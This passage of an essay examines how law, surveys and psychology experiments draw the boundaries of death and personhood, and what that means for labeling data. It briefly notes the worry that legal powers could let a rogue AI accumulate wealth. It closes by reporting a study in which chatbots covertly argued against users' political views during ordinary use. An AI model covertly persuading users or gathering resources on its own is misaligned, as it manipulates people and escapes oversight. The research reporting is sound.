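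Tony Rost, writing in The Regulatory Review, objects to the bills on similar grounds. Rost argues that legal definitions of death rest on broad scientific agreement, while these bills treat an unsettled question as settled, even though the AI company Anthropic calls its own model's moral status "deeply uncertain". This slightly overstates the agreement about death, because doctors agreed on the tests without agreeing on what death is. The contrast still holds for the tests, because there is no comparable test for consciousness in AI. Rost does not argue for AI personhood, but recommends that such laws expire after ten years unless legislators renew them, or that a major scientific assessment trigger a review.

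AI Frontiers gives a practical argument for keeping the option open. If an autonomous AI agent caused harm and no human was clearly at fault, a court might want to fine the agent, which would be possible only if it could own property. An agent with its own goals might also obey the law to protect its assets, whether or not it was conscious. The article concedes that the same powers could help a rogue system accumulate wealth, and that a company could copy an AI voter a million times. It adds that the bans do not address whether AI agents could run a corporation, which is already a legal person.

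Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, oppose personhood for AI. They argue that rights like a human's must be grounded in consciousness, that current neural networks are unlikely to be conscious, and that even a conscious system made of swarms of copies would have the wrong kind of consciousness. They also regard corporate-style personhood for AI as dangerous. New evidence about AI systems could weaken or strengthen their arguments. A statute that excludes AI by name does not depend on such evidence, so a model trained on the statute would learn the exclusion but not what might justify it.

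### One boundary or many

Legislatures and courts have settled most of these disputes by making something a person for one purpose without changing its status for others.

| Who or what | Treated as a person or child for | Not for | Stated ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enslaved people before 1865 | Criminal trials, representation in Congress | Most civil rights | Past usage, owners' property |
| Frozen embryo in Alabama | Wrongful death suits | Homicide law | The wording of each statute |
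| Fetus in Kentucky | Homicide by someone else | Homicide by the pregnant woman | Limits of the fetal homicide laws |
| Corporation | Contracts, lawsuits, some constitutional rights | Habeas corpus | Usefulness, legal duties |
| Whanganui River | Rights and duties in law, through guardians | Overriding existing private property | Settlement of Māori claims |
| Pet in Utah | Enforcing a trust for its care | Other rights | Carrying out the owner's wishes |

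The last example comes from the Nonhuman Rights Project, which is suing to overturn Utah's ban, arguing that it takes power from judges. The group says Utah already treats pets as persons for this limited purpose. The case was still pending in June 2026, according to The Regulatory Review.

In 1926 the philosopher John Dewey concluded from practices like these that "person" in law means whatever the law makes it mean. On this view, asking whether an embryo is *really* a legal person is like asking at what age someone is really an adult, when the law sets different ages for driving, voting and buying alcohol. A developer should record the statute and the purpose with each label, which will remove most of the apparent contradictions. A model trained on Alabama's labels for frozen embryos without the statutes would minimize log loss by outputting the share of "child" labels. That share might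 be 50 percent, which would be wrong under both laws.

Many philosophers reply that moral status is a single property, which the law reflects imperfectly. Corporations and rivers are poor counterexamples, because legislators can make something a legal person to benefit the people connected to it. And Dewey's account does not explain what was wrong with *Dred Scott*. If a person is whoever the law recognizes as one, the most Taney could have done wrong was misread the statutes and histories. People condemn the ruling because Scott had a claim to freedom regardless of what those sources contained.

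That argument shows that a moral standard exists outside the law, at least in the minds of people who condemn the ruling, but it doesn't show that the standard draws a single line. Someone could believe that Scott's owner wronged him because he had the same interests as any other man, and also that moral status comes in degrees, with an elephant owed more than a mouse. The purpose-specific rulings are strong evidence that the legal term "person" has no single boundary. They provide very little evidence about moral status either way, because the judges and legislators usually decided on other grounds, such as statutory wording, liability or property.

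A developer who wanted a model to learn moral status from legal records would therefore have to correct for the reason behind each decision. The corporate cases should count for almost nothing. The embryo cases might count for something, since a constitutional amendment about the sanctity of life expresses a moral view, though only that of the voters who passed it. *Dred Scott* should count against the conclusion it reached. To make these corrections, the developer would already need the kind of moral view that the model was supposed to learn from the labels.

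### What the law of death has and the law of persons lacks

Legislators defining death could leave the examination to doctors. Neurologists who disagree about the hypothalamus still agree on how to test for a pupil reflex, and in Jahi McMath's case a judge could appoint an outside expert to repeat the examination. No profession has that role for personhood. Embryologists can date an embryo and biologists can describe an elephant's memory, but courts do not ask either group to determine who is a person. Britain's Animal Sentience Committee comes closer than most institutions, but it advises on whether ministers have properly considered how policy affects the welfare of animals as sentient beings, not on whether animals have legal rights.

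People who disagree about death also tend to agree on which evidence is relevant. Shewmon and his critics both wanted to know whether McMath could respond to commands. People who disagree about personhood often disagree about whether any finding would help. More knowledge of fetal development would not move someone who thinks that a human life has full moral status from conception, or someone who thinks that a pregnant woman's claim over her own body comes first. In Happy's case, both sides accepted the main facts about elephants' minds, but the majority ruled that those facts were not the test.

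The consequences of personhood are also easier to divide than those of death. A legislature can let a company own land without letting it vote or deciding whether it is a person overall. A court can treat a frozen embryo as a child in one lawsuit without limiting anyone's freedom. This flexibility fails when two claims concern the same body, because giving a fetus an enforceable right to stay alive affects what the pregnant woman may do.

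In Aden Hailu's case, the Nevada Supreme Court could send back a question for medical experts to answer. New York's judges had no such question in the case of Happy, an elephant, because the experts had already answered everything the Nonhuman Rights Project asked them about elephants.

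## Surveys of who people think is dead or a person

Legislators and judges set the legal meanings of "dead" and "person" without surveying the public. A developer who wants labels that reflect common usage needs surveys in which researchers describe a patient to many people and record each answer. Researchers have run such surveys on brain death in several countries, and the resulting labels depend heavily on who answers and exactly what they are asked.

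### Three patients in Ohio

*Death and organ procurement* (Siminoff, Burant and Youngner, 2004) reported a survey of 1,351 Ohio adults, conducted by calling random telephone numbers. Interviewers described three hypothetical patients and asked whether each was dead. Of the respondents, 86.2 percent said the brain-dead patient was dead, 57.2 percent said the patient in a coma was, and 34.1 percent said the patient in a persistent vegetative state was. Ohio law counted only the brain-dead patient as dead.

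A model trained on the full split would output roughly those three shares, so it would at least rank the patients sensibly. A model trained on majority labels would call the comatose patient dead, although the law considers that patient alive. Some of the 57.2 percent who gave that answer may have meant it. *Abandon the Dead Donor Rule or Change the Definition of Death?* (2004), a reply to the Ohio study, describes the coma as irreversible, and people who think death is the permanent loss of consciousness would count such a patient as dead. But they should then count the vegetative patient as dead too. Since 57.2 − 34.1 = 23.1, at least 23 percent of respondents called the comatose patient dead but not the vegetative one. Those people either applied some other rule or misunderstood one of the conditions.

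Other writers often cite the Ohio study's finding that only 33.7 percent of respondents believed a brain-dead person is legally dead. *A scoping review of the perceptions of death* (Skowronski, Ramnani and colleagues, 2021) also gives the other answers, with 43.3 percent describing brain-dead patients as "as good as dead" and 16.3 percent considering them alive. Respondents who chose "as good as dead" may or may not have known the law. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's *Many people still misunderstand "brain death" and its relation to organ donation* nevertheless reports the result as a third who "knew" it. *What Does the Public Need to Know About Brain Death?* (Busl, 2020) cites the third as evidence of poor public education and omits the 86.2 percent who answered "dead" to another question in the survey. A developer using these responses would therefore have found that either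 86 percent or 34 percent said "dead", depending on the question.

The Ohio respondents also gave answers that are hard to reconcile. Zheng, Sutherland and colleagues (2022) note in *Public Understandings of the Definition and Determination of Death* that 30 percent of them agreed that a person is dead only when the heart has stopped. At least 16 percent must therefore have both agreed with that statement and called the brain-dead patient dead. Perhaps these people thought the patient's heart had stopped, since nearly 60 percent of respondents wrongly thought that doctors turn off the ventilator before removing organs.

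Willingness to donate organs is a poor measure of whether someone thinks a patient is dead. A third of the Ohio respondents would have donated the organs of at least one patient they had just called alive. *The Ohio Study in Light of National Data and Clinical Experience* (Schmidt, 2004) found the Ohio results "strikingly consistent" with a national study. Schmidt adds that many families will donate once they conclude that a brain injury is not survivable, whether or not the patient meets every criterion for brain death. More recent surveys ask mainly about donation. HRSA's *2025 National Survey of Organ Donation Attitudes and Practices* (2025) found 93 percent support for donation among 10,008 American adults. In Britain, *Willing to Donate?* (Tan, Cruse and colleagues, 2026) found that 73 percent of 505 adults would probably or definitely agree to donation by a brain-dead relative, but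 the participants had already been told that the relative "has died". A developer who labeled registered donors as accepting the brain standard would be assigning them a view that registration does not establish.

### Teaching people before asking them

In *An Investigation into the Public's Attitude Toward Opting out of Brain Death*, Ludka, Hurse and Brummett (2025) tried to make sure participants understood brain death before asking for their opinions. In late 2023, they showed 1,386 American adults a two-minute video about brain death and gave them a five-question quiz. The average score was 88 percent. Participants then read about C.H., a patient on a ventilator who is unconscious, cannot breathe unaided and has no brainstem reflexes. A neurologist tells the family that C.H. is brain-dead, but the family objects that C.H. isn't dead until the heart stops. When asked about current US law,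 81.1 percent of participants said that C.H. was dead.

| Age | Said C.H. was legally dead | Average quiz score (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 71.3% | 4.11 |
| 25–34 | 67.4% | 4.26 |
| 35–44 | 78.1% | 4.25 |
| 45–54 | 81.9% | 4.40 |
| 55–64 | 88.7% | 4.66 |
| 65 and over | 91.0% | 4.72 |

If a developer recorded each rater's age, a model could learn that people over 65 say "dead" more often than 30-year-olds do. That would help it predict answers but not learn the law, which doesn't depend on the rater's age.

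A single survey can't explain the age gap either. People may come to accept the legal standard as they grow older, in which case the overall share could stay near 81 percent for decades. Or people born later may accept it less throughout their lives, in which case the share would fall as they replace older generations. This second pattern would be concept drift, and a developer could detect it only by repeating the survey.

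Ludka and colleagues also asked what the hospital should do, and participants agreed much less about this. Of all participants, 41.9 percent thought the hospital should have to continue treatment if the family rejects brain death, but only 24.4 percent would ask for this for their own body and 27.3 percent for a relative's. Among those who had said that C.H. was legally dead, 34.1 percent would still require treatment, and 43.4 percent wanted the medical team to attempt resuscitation at the family's request if the heart stopped. (The paper's discussion gives the first of these figures as "nearly a quarter", but its results give 34.1 percent.) The paper's figures imply that about 75 percent of those who thought C.H. was legally alive would require treatment.

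Ludka and colleagues infer that some people who know the law don't believe that brain death is death. That is probably true, but their questions can't establish how many. A participant might think C.H. is dead and still want the hospital to give way to a grieving family. The gap between what participants would require for strangers and what they would want for themselves suggests that many were being tolerant of the family's wishes. A model trained on the treatment question would learn something about how much say people give to families, so reading its output as a view about death would be a mistake.

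### What the law says and what people believe

In *An Investigation into U.S. Muslim Attitudes Toward Opting out of Brain Death* (2026), Neiroukh, Brummett and colleagues surveyed 1,045 Muslim adults in the United States, again after a video and a knowledge test. They asked separately about the legal status of brain death and about respondents' own beliefs. Seventy-two percent answered the legal question correctly, and 41 percent considered the patient alive by their own beliefs.

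Those two groups must overlap, because 72 and 41 percent add up to 113 percent. At least 13 percent of the sample, or about 136 people, said both that the law counts the patient as dead and that they themselves consider the patient alive. Based on the published percentages, the overlap could be as large as 41 percent, if everyone who considered the patient alive also knew the law.

People in the overlap can truthfully label the same patient "dead" or "alive" without contradicting themselves, so the label a developer collects depends on the wording of the question. Asking about the law would yield 72 percent "dead", while asking about belief would yield at most 59 percent. Collecting more data would not close this gap, because both figures are accurate. A developer who stores only the patient and the label, without the question, loses the difference.

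Seventy percent of these respondents thought hospitals should have to continue treatment when families object. By the same arithmetic, at least 42 percent held that view and also answered correctly about the law.

The Muslim survey also shows why group labels collected from a general sample may not transfer. In the national survey, men, white people and people with higher incomes were less inclined than others to require continued treatment, but among Muslims the same traits predicted more support for a right to opt out of brain death. A model that learned demographic patterns from the national sample, which included only 36 Muslims, would have adjusted its predictions for Muslims in the wrong direction on all three traits.

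### Canada, Australia, Brazil and Poland

For *When is a person dead?*, Sarti, Honarmand and colleagues (2023) surveyed 2,000 adults in Canada about two men in intensive care. Doctors had found the first man brain-dead after a motorbike crash. The second still had a little brain function, but his heart stopped after doctors withdrew treatment, and a doctor declared him dead five minutes later. Of the respondents, 67.2 percent said the first man was dead, and 81.2 percent said the second was.

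These totals don't show how often individuals judged the two men differently. About 24 percent called only the second man dead, and 10 percent called only the first man dead. Another 57 percent called both men dead, which is correct under accepted medical standards. A developer who concluded from the two majorities that most Canadians accept both standards would be right, but by a much smaller margin than either total suggests.

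The Canadians could also answer "unsure", and 13.7 percent did so about the brain-dead man. Ludka and colleagues compare their own 81 percent with the Canadian 67 percent and point out that only their participants had watched a video. But 78 percent of the Canadians who gave a definite answer said "dead", which removes most of the gap. The American question was also about the law, whereas the Canadian one was simply whether the man was dead. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about the video's effect.

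Later in the Canadian survey, 1,599 people said that doctors should stop the brain-dead man's treatment. When asked why, 1,391 of them agreed, or leaned toward agreeing, that one reason was that he was dead. Only 1,344 people in the whole sample had called him dead at the start, so at least 47 had shifted their view within a few minutes. In the group, 95.7 percent also agreed that his quality of life would be poor without brain function, although it is odd to speak of a dead man's quality of life. Many respondents may have used "dead" to mean something like "beyond help".

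A survey of 1,017 adults in Australia found a similar pattern. In *Death, dying and donation* (Skowronski, O'Leary and colleagues, 2020), 70.2 percent agreed that a brain-dead patient was dead, and 75.7 percent would have removed life support, including 136 people who had not agreed that the patient was dead. If the patient had wanted to donate, 45.6 percent would have let surgeons take the organs even if this caused death. The researchers suggest that doctors should talk to the public more about prognosis and less about whether the patient has died. For developers, this implies that some "dead" labels record a judgment that treatment is pointless, which people also make about patients who are plainly alive.

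| Survey | Respondents | Question about the brain-dead patient | "Dead" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siminoff and colleagues | 1,351 Ohio adults | Is this patient dead? | 86.2% |
| Skowronski and colleagues | 1,017 Australian adults | Is this patient dead? | 70.2% |
| Sarti and colleagues | 2,000 Canadian adults | Is this man dead? ("Unsure" allowed) | 67.2% |
| Ludka and colleagues | 1,386 US adults, after a video | Dead under US law? | 81.1% |
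| Neiroukh and colleagues | 1,045 US Muslims, after a video | Dead under US law? | 72% |
| Neiroukh and colleagues | The same people | Alive by your own beliefs? | At most 59% |

Brazilian figures are much lower, though the samples are weaker. In a 2012 study of 136 patients at one hospital, summarized in the 2021 review by Skowronski and colleagues, 77 percent did not think of brain death as death. More than a quarter did not trust the diagnosis at all, and over half trusted it only partly. A later Brazilian study, *Analysis of knowledge of the general population and health professionals*, found that only half of the public said they knew what brain death was. However, an earlier Brazilian study had reported 86.7 percent correct answers.

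A single survey can be a poor guide to national opinion, and Poland is the clearest example. In *A Survey of 1000 Respondents on the Polish Population’s Knowledge and Attitudes*, only 10.4 percent thought that death requires the heart to stop as well as the brain. In four other Polish surveys, the share was 38.5, 49, 50.4 and 69.3 percent. Opinion in one country is unlikely to vary that much, and random error with a thousand respondents would account for only about three points, so most of the spread probably comes from how the questions were worded and whom the researchers recruited.

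### Ignorance and disagreement

Better information can resolve only the disagreement that comes from ignorance, but ignorance is common. In Ohio, 28 percent of respondents thought that brain-dead patients can still hear. Busl cites an analysis that found misinformation in 72 percent of news articles about brain death, and another study in which only 28 percent of brain-dead patients' relatives could define the condition correctly. Some of Tan and colleagues' British respondents explained their choices in words that better fit a vegetative state.

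Participants who said that C.H. was legally dead also scored higher on the quiz, averaging 4.56 out of 5, compared with 3.92 for those who said C.H. was alive. People with advanced degrees scored slightly lower than people with bachelor's degrees, so more general education didn't always mean more knowledge of these facts. Religious and age differences in attitudes to treatment remained after Ludka and colleagues adjusted for quiz scores, which is good evidence that these differences don't come only from misunderstanding the five facts on the quiz.

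In Canada, the 656 people who doubted that the first man was dead were asked what might persuade them. Nearly half chose more information about how doctors had determined that he was dead, about 30 percent chose seeing the brain scans, and only 8.4 percent said that they would not change their minds. Sarti and colleagues see this as an opportunity for education. It may be, but it is easy and polite to tell a pollster that more information might help, and nobody gave these people the information to see whether it changed their minds. Some of their choices, such as a third doctor's opinion, also concern trust in this particular diagnosis rather than whether brain death is death.

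People who already know the facts are a better test, and many of them still disagree. *The impact of clinical education on knowledge and attitudes towards brain death* compared Polish medical students before and during clinical training. Almost all the students in both groups knew that brain death is irreversible, but only 37 percent of the preclinical students and 51 percent of the clinical students agreed that it is equivalent to cardiopulmonary death. With 169 students, the difference between the groups could be due to chance. *Death pluralism* (Díaz-Cobacho, Molina-Pérez and Rodríguez-Arias, 2023) cites a survey of rabbis in which 97 percent knew that brain death and cardiopulmonary death are medically and legally equivalent, but one in four believed that brain death is not death. At least 22 percent therefore knew the standard and rejected it.

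Surveys of clinicians show a similar pattern. The largest study in the 2021 review covered 19,537 critical-care staff in 11 countries, who judged whether brain death is "a valid determination of death". Agreement ranged from 94.7 percent in Norway to 36.4 percent in Japan. The Japanese figure, from 2010, may partly reflect the country's opt-in rule for brain death. Doctors accepted brain death more often than nurses did. Acceptance was also higher in countries with higher rates of organ donation, but it's unclear whether acceptance encourages donation or donation encourages acceptance.

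Clinicians who agree on the label may still give incompatible reasons for it. In 1989, researchers in Cleveland interviewed 195 doctors and nurses whose work was likely to involve organ donation. Of these, 95 percent counted a patient who had lost all brain function as dead, but 58 percent did not use any coherent concept of death consistently. In a 2012 survey of American neurologists, 48 percent equated death with irreversible loss of consciousness, the higher-brain view. *The Understanding of Human Death by Polish Early Career Pre-Specialist Physicians* found that most of these young doctors accepted the official criteria but understood death in ways that conflict with Poland's binding definition. Replacing lay raters with doctors would therefore give a developer more consistent labels for brain-dead patients, but not a shared rule for other patients.

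### Embryos, animals and AI systems

Polls about personhood seldom describe a case in as much detail, and many ask about a label and its consequences together. In a 2022 Pew Research Center survey, 56 percent of American adults said their views fit at least somewhat with the statement that life begins at conception, so the fetus is a person with rights. But 72 percent said the same of the statement that the decision about an abortion should be the pregnant woman's alone, and a third accepted both statements.

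Two years later, after Alabama's supreme court ruled on frozen embryos, Axios and Ipsos asked Americans about treating such embryos as people and holding anyone who destroys them legally responsible. Two-thirds were opposed. The two polls don't conflict, because a frozen embryo differs from a fetus, but the second also combined personhood with legal responsibility. A model trained on both sets of answers would need the full questions to interpret them.

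Gallup found in 2015 that 32 percent of Americans thought animals should have the same rights as people to be free from harm and exploitation, while 62 percent favored some protection but accepted using animals for human benefit. In other Gallup polls from that decade, about 5 percent called themselves vegetarian. So roughly a quarter of Americans must have endorsed equal protection for animals and also eaten them. They may have been thinking of pets, or of cruelty rather than slaughter, or they may not have acted on their beliefs. A developer who wants a model to learn people's view of animals has to decide whether poll answers or food purchases are the better label, because the two would teach the model very different boundaries.

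Opinions about AI vary even more with the form of the question. In a 2023 survey by the Sentience Institute, an American research group, one in five adults believed that some AI system was already sentient, and 38 percent supported legal rights for sentient AI. Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming (2024) asked 300 Americans to rate ChatGPT's capacity for experience on a scale, and 67 percent gave it at least some chance of being conscious. A person who thinks there is a 10 percent chance would answer "no" to the first question but count among the 67 percent in the second. In a 2024 survey by Noemi Dreksler and colleagues, the median estimate of the chance that AI with subjective experience will exist by 2034 was 30 percent among the public and 25 percent among AI researchers. These answers predate today's AI agents.

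### Reflection and majorities

Most of these answers took people a few minutes. Participants in the American survey expected to spend about 12 minutes on it, for between $1 and $2.57. Of those who wanted the hospital to continue treating C.H., only 68 percent chose a treatment, such as the ventilator, that would keep the heart beating. Ludka and colleagues think that a brief reminder from a clinician would lead most of the others to make their answers consistent. They are probably right, which means that most of the remaining 32 percent gave answers they would revise almost at once.

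It is harder to predict how longer reflection would affect people's answers. Some of the Canadians who doubted that the first man was dead might accept the diagnosis after seeing his scans. Others who now say "dead" might change their minds on learning that such a body can grow, heal and carry a pregnancy. Respondents' confidence doesn't show which answers would last. The Canadians who called the man dead were more confident than those who said he was not (8.5 against 6.7 out of 10), but they had not heard the arguments on either side. To find out which answers last, researchers would have to give the same people the best case for each view, let them discuss it, and ask again weeks later. Even then, a person who says that a relative's body should be taken off a ventilator might decide differently at the bedside.

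A large majority does not show that an answer is correct. In the 18th century, the Marquis de Condorcet proved that a majority vote becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows, provided that each voter is more likely than not to be right and that they judge independently. If each voter is instead slightly more likely to be wrong, the majority becomes almost certain to be wrong. On brain death, many people have learned from the same inaccurate news stories, so their judgments aren't independent, and nobody can check how often they are right without first settling what death is.

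If death is partly a matter of choice, Condorcet's theorem doesn't apply, because there is no independent fact for voters to find. A majority then has some claim to set the default rule, but not automatically to impose it on people who reject it for themselves. Among Ludka and colleagues' participants, 41.9 percent would have required hospitals to give way to a family that rejected the rule.

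## Experiments that shift people's boundary judgments

Surveys can show that people disagree about a patient, but the people who disagree usually differ in many other ways. In an experiment, researchers can keep the case the same, vary one thing around it, and see whether people's answers change. Psychologists have done this with the mix of cases people see, the wording of the question and, most recently, arguments from a chatbot.

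### When clear cases become rare

In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed 21 Harvard students 1,000 dots, one at a time, that ranged from very purple to very blue. The students judged whether each dot was blue. For some of them, half the dots came from the blue end of the range throughout. For the others, that share began to fall after 200 dots and eventually reached 6 percent. The first group judged each color the same way at the end as at the start. The second group began to call some colors blue that it had earlier called not blue.

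The same thing happened when 48 students judged whether computer-generated faces were threatening, and when 84 students acted as members of a research ethics board. In the ethics task, which is the closest to a moral boundary, the students approved or rejected 240 short proposals that online raters had scored for acceptability. One ambiguous proposal involved giving people a plant as a remedy for itching when it would actually make them itch. In one group, the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4 percent, and those students began to reject more of the ambiguous ones.

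Levari and colleagues measured the effect with a coefficient that describes how far one group's labeling changed over time relative to the other's. It was 12.5 (standard error 1.75) for the first dot study, 4.8 (0.86) for the faces and 5.1 (1.02) for the proposals, all clearly above zero. The coefficients aren't percentages of changed answers, and the three tasks used different scales, so the smaller coefficient for the proposals doesn't necessarily mean that ethical judgments moved less than judgments of color.

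The shift still appeared when the researchers told students that blue dots would become rarer, and when they asked students to judge each color consistently. Adding a chance to win $10 for consistency made the shift smaller but did not remove it. When blue dots became more common instead, students called fewer of the borderline dots blue.

In *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness*, Speerforck, Jürgensen and colleagues (2024) repeated the ethics design with 138 students in Germany, who judged whether briefly described behaviors were part of a mental illness. As clear cases became rarer, students applied the label more widely, for example to a person who has few social contacts and tends to withdraw. The effect was small (p = 0.02), and the researchers calculated that a study of this size would detect such an effect only about 65 percent of the time. This is weaker evidence than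 the color result, which *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* reports replicating in two experiments.

The effect isn't universal. Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, point to studies in which it appeared in judgments of women's body size but not men's. Other researchers have found that older adults shift their judgments less than younger ones. Most participants in the original studies were around 20, so a developer with older annotators might see a smaller effect.

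### Why the boundary moves, and when it moves the other way

One explanation is range-frequency theory, which the psychologist Allen Parducci proposed in 1965. Under this theory, people judge an item partly by where it falls between the most extreme items they have seen and partly by how it ranks among all of them. If most of the clearly unethical proposals disappear, an ambiguous one ranks among the worst of those that remain. Levari later found that adding more extreme examples of the rare category reduced or removed the effect, which fits the theory.

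A rival explanation is that the last few cases, and the answers people gave to them, influence each new answer. This happens even when the mix of cases is constant, but it pushes answers steadily in one direction only when the mix changes. The two explanations are hard to separate because models based on either kind of mechanism can predict the color results.

Feedback can reverse the effect. People who search for targets such as weapons in luggage scans usually miss a larger share of them as they become rarer, the opposite of what the students did with the dots. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) found that the difference depended largely on whether people learned if their answers were correct. People became more reluctant to report a rare category when they got feedback, while those who got none became more willing.

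Simple neural networks also move in the opposite direction from the students. Albrecht and Spektor trained a very small network on 500 examples split evenly between two categories, then on 500 in which one category was rare. When they tested it on a set where the same category was rare, it identified every member of the common category but only 61 percent of the rare one. The network learned from a label on each example, so its training resembled the feedback condition more than the students' task. A developer therefore can't assume that a model trained on shifting human labels will copy the human shift. The annotators may widen the rare category while the training narrows it, and the two errors may not cancel.

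### Annotators who see a filtered stream

Developers often send people only the cases that software can't label with confidence, which changes the mix of cases much as the experiments did. Suppose annotators start with patient descriptions ranging from healthy people to decomposing bodies, and an automatic filter then learns to remove the obvious deaths. If the students' pattern holds, the annotators will start calling more borderline patients dead, such as those in a vegetative state. If the filter removes the obviously living patients instead, the shift should go the other way. Either shift would meet the formal definition of concept drift, even though neither the patients nor anyone's values had changed.

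Levari and colleagues did not test judgments of death. Annotators who apply a written legal standard may also be more consistent than students who rely on their own sense of "blue" or "unethical". The effect is most likely to matter where a developer asks annotators for an intuitive answer.

The experiments also suggest some precautions. The students who saw a constant mix didn't shift, so a developer could keep a fixed share of clear cases in the stream even though their labels are already known. Showing annotators the same few cases at the start and end of a session would reveal any shift, and recording the order of the labels would let the developer correct for it. Check questions with known answers are a more doubtful remedy, because they give annotators feedback and might make them too reluctant to use a rare label. The developer would also have to decide which answer to mark as correct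 for a brain-dead patient.

### "More dead than dead"

In 2011 the psychologists Kurt Gray, Anne Knickman and Daniel Wegner reported that people credit a patient in a vegetative state with less of a mind than a dead person. Participants read that a truck hit David's car and that he then recovered, died or entered a vegetative state. They rated six statements, such as "David has a personality", from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree). The average was 1.77 if he had recovered, −0.29 if he had died and −1.73 if he was in a vegetative state. The researchers thought this was because people implicitly believe in an afterlife or in a mind separate from the body.

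Gomes, Parrott and Shepherd (2016), in *More Dead than Dead?*, suspected that the questions had skewed the answers. If you ask someone who has just finished *Anna Karenina* whether Anna loves her son, they will think about the whole novel rather than answer "no" on the grounds that she is dead by the end. Participants who read that David had died might likewise have described him as he was when alive. The original description of the vegetative state was also loaded. Participants read that David's body was "technically 'alive'" and that all of his brain was destroyed except the part that kept him breathing, much like the victim of Yudkowsky's second poison.

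Gomes and colleagues repeated the original descriptions in their first study (186 participants) and added a more neutral one. In their second study (193 participants), they began each statement with "After his accident", "After his death" or "After his recovery".

| What happened to David | Average rating, original statements | Average rating, with the time stated |
|---|---|---|
| He recovered | 2.08 | 2.25 |
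| He died | 0.43 | −1.70 |
| Vegetative state, neutral description | −0.23 | −1.68 |
| Vegetative state, original description | −1.50 | −2.12 |

Once the statements specified a time, the dead man's average fell by more than two points and nearly matched the average for the patient in the neutral description. A gap between the dead man and the patient in the original description remained among the most religious third of participants, who may sincerely believe that a soul outlives the body. For everyone else, the 2011 result most plausibly came mainly from an unclear question. *How people perceive the minds of the dead* nevertheless repeats the finding that people sometimes see more mind in the dead than in vegetative patients.

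Participants rated David's mind, not whether he is dead. The results still matter for labels, because ratings on the original statements differed by 1.27 points between two descriptions of the same diagnosis. The way a developer words case descriptions can therefore influence annotators' answers, and the quotation marks around "alive" may contribute to this effect.

### One idea of death or several

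In *Minds, brains, and hearts*, Neiders and Dranseika (2020) asked people which criterion should determine death. Most chose one of the three criteria that philosophers and doctors discuss (whole-brain, higher-brain, or heart and lungs), but they differed widely over which one. They also tended to choose a less restrictive criterion for themselves than for their closest relatives.

The difference between people's answers for themselves and for relatives is hard to explain if they were only reporting a biological fact, because the same injury would kill either person at the same point. It makes more sense if they were weighing risks, since someone may accept an early declaration of death for themselves but want more certainty before giving up on a child. However, the question was about how death *should* be determined, so a person could hold a single concept of death and still want a wider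 margin of safety for some people. The result is good evidence that people prefer different rules depending on whose death is at issue, but weaker evidence that the same person has several concepts of death.

Some people may call a patient dead because they want her organs to be available. The two-group test suggested earlier would show whether they do, since it changes only whether surgeons may then take her heart. Surveys about donation offer only indirect evidence. Dranseika and Neiders, in a reply to the philosopher Peter Singer, cite a survey that found apparent public support for donation even in a scenario that openly broke the dead donor rule. People who would allow that don't need to call the donor dead first. In the 2020 study, most participants' preferences fitted the rule, so a wish to allow donation could more easily have influenced their judgment of whether the patient was dead,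 or that judgment could have limited their support for donation.

Moral feelings can accompany different judgments of fact. In *Explanatory Judgment, Moral Offense and Value-Free Science*, participants rated research reports with morally offensive conclusions as less convincing than neutral ones (3.36 versus 3.73 on average) and less well conducted. This evidence bears only indirectly on judgments about death, and the offensive and neutral reports described different research, so other differences between them may explain some of the gap.

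### Discussion

Discussing a case might bring people's moral judgments closer together because it exposes mistakes and raises reasons they hadn't considered, or only because it pressures the minority to agree.

Joaquin Navajas and colleagues (2019) asked more than 3,000 people at live events to rate how acceptable a controversial action was in several moral scenarios, and then to discuss their ratings in groups of three. Groups often reached agreement when members with extreme views were unsure and a member with a moderate view was confident. The confident moderate had the most influence on the group's answer. Such agreement depends on members' confidence as well as the quality of their arguments.

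Discussion can move like-minded groups further from everyone else. In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie brought together small groups from two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, to discuss climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Afterward, people agreed more within their groups, but the two cities were further apart, even in their private answers. A developer who let annotators from one hospital or church discuss brain death before labeling might therefore get more consistent labels that represent the wider population less well.

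Some moral judgments change little when challenged. *Just wrong?* describes studies of moral dumbfounding, in which people keep a judgment after failing to justify it. Participants in non-Western countries judged scenarios such as eating human flesh, defended their answers, and then judged the scenarios again. In one study, 79.6 percent called one action wrong before the challenge and 80.1 percent did afterward. The largest change in the published results was a fall from 29.6 to 18.6 percent, for one scenario in another study. These are totals, so switches in opposite directions could have canceled out.

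Answers collected minutes after a discussion can't show whether its effects last. In the 2019 experiment America in One Room, more than 500 voters spent a weekend discussing policy, and a year later their voting still differed from a comparison group's. This shows that a weekend of discussion can have lasting political effects, but voting differs from judging whether a patient is dead or still a person.

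### Chatbots that argue

AI systems can now also influence the people whose judgments they learn from. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 registered voters a chatbot to use for ordinary tasks. After four weeks, some of the chatbots began to argue subtly against their user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income.

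The open conversation moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points in the direction the chatbot argued. Eight weeks of covert argument moved it by 1 point, which was not distinguishable from zero, although a broader three-question scale showed a slight shift. One reason is that basic income seldom came up. Even after the researchers added features that encouraged people to talk about economics, 40 percent of the covert group never saw it mentioned. People who did see the arguments still moved much less than those in the open conversation, perhaps because a passing remark is weaker than a sustained case.

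Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it, and they expect smaller effects on polarized subjects such as abortion. Abortion also came up in only 0.04 percent of conversations, so a chatbot would have few natural chances to argue covertly about the status of a fetus. But many people know little about brain death and have never had to take a position on it, which makes their answers easier to change. A family with a relative on a ventilator may also raise the subject themselves and ask follow-up questions for an hour. That is closer to the open conversation than to the covert one, although grief and religious belief could make the family harder to persuade than a paid participant. The 21 points are a reason for concern about such conversations but not an estimate of their effect.

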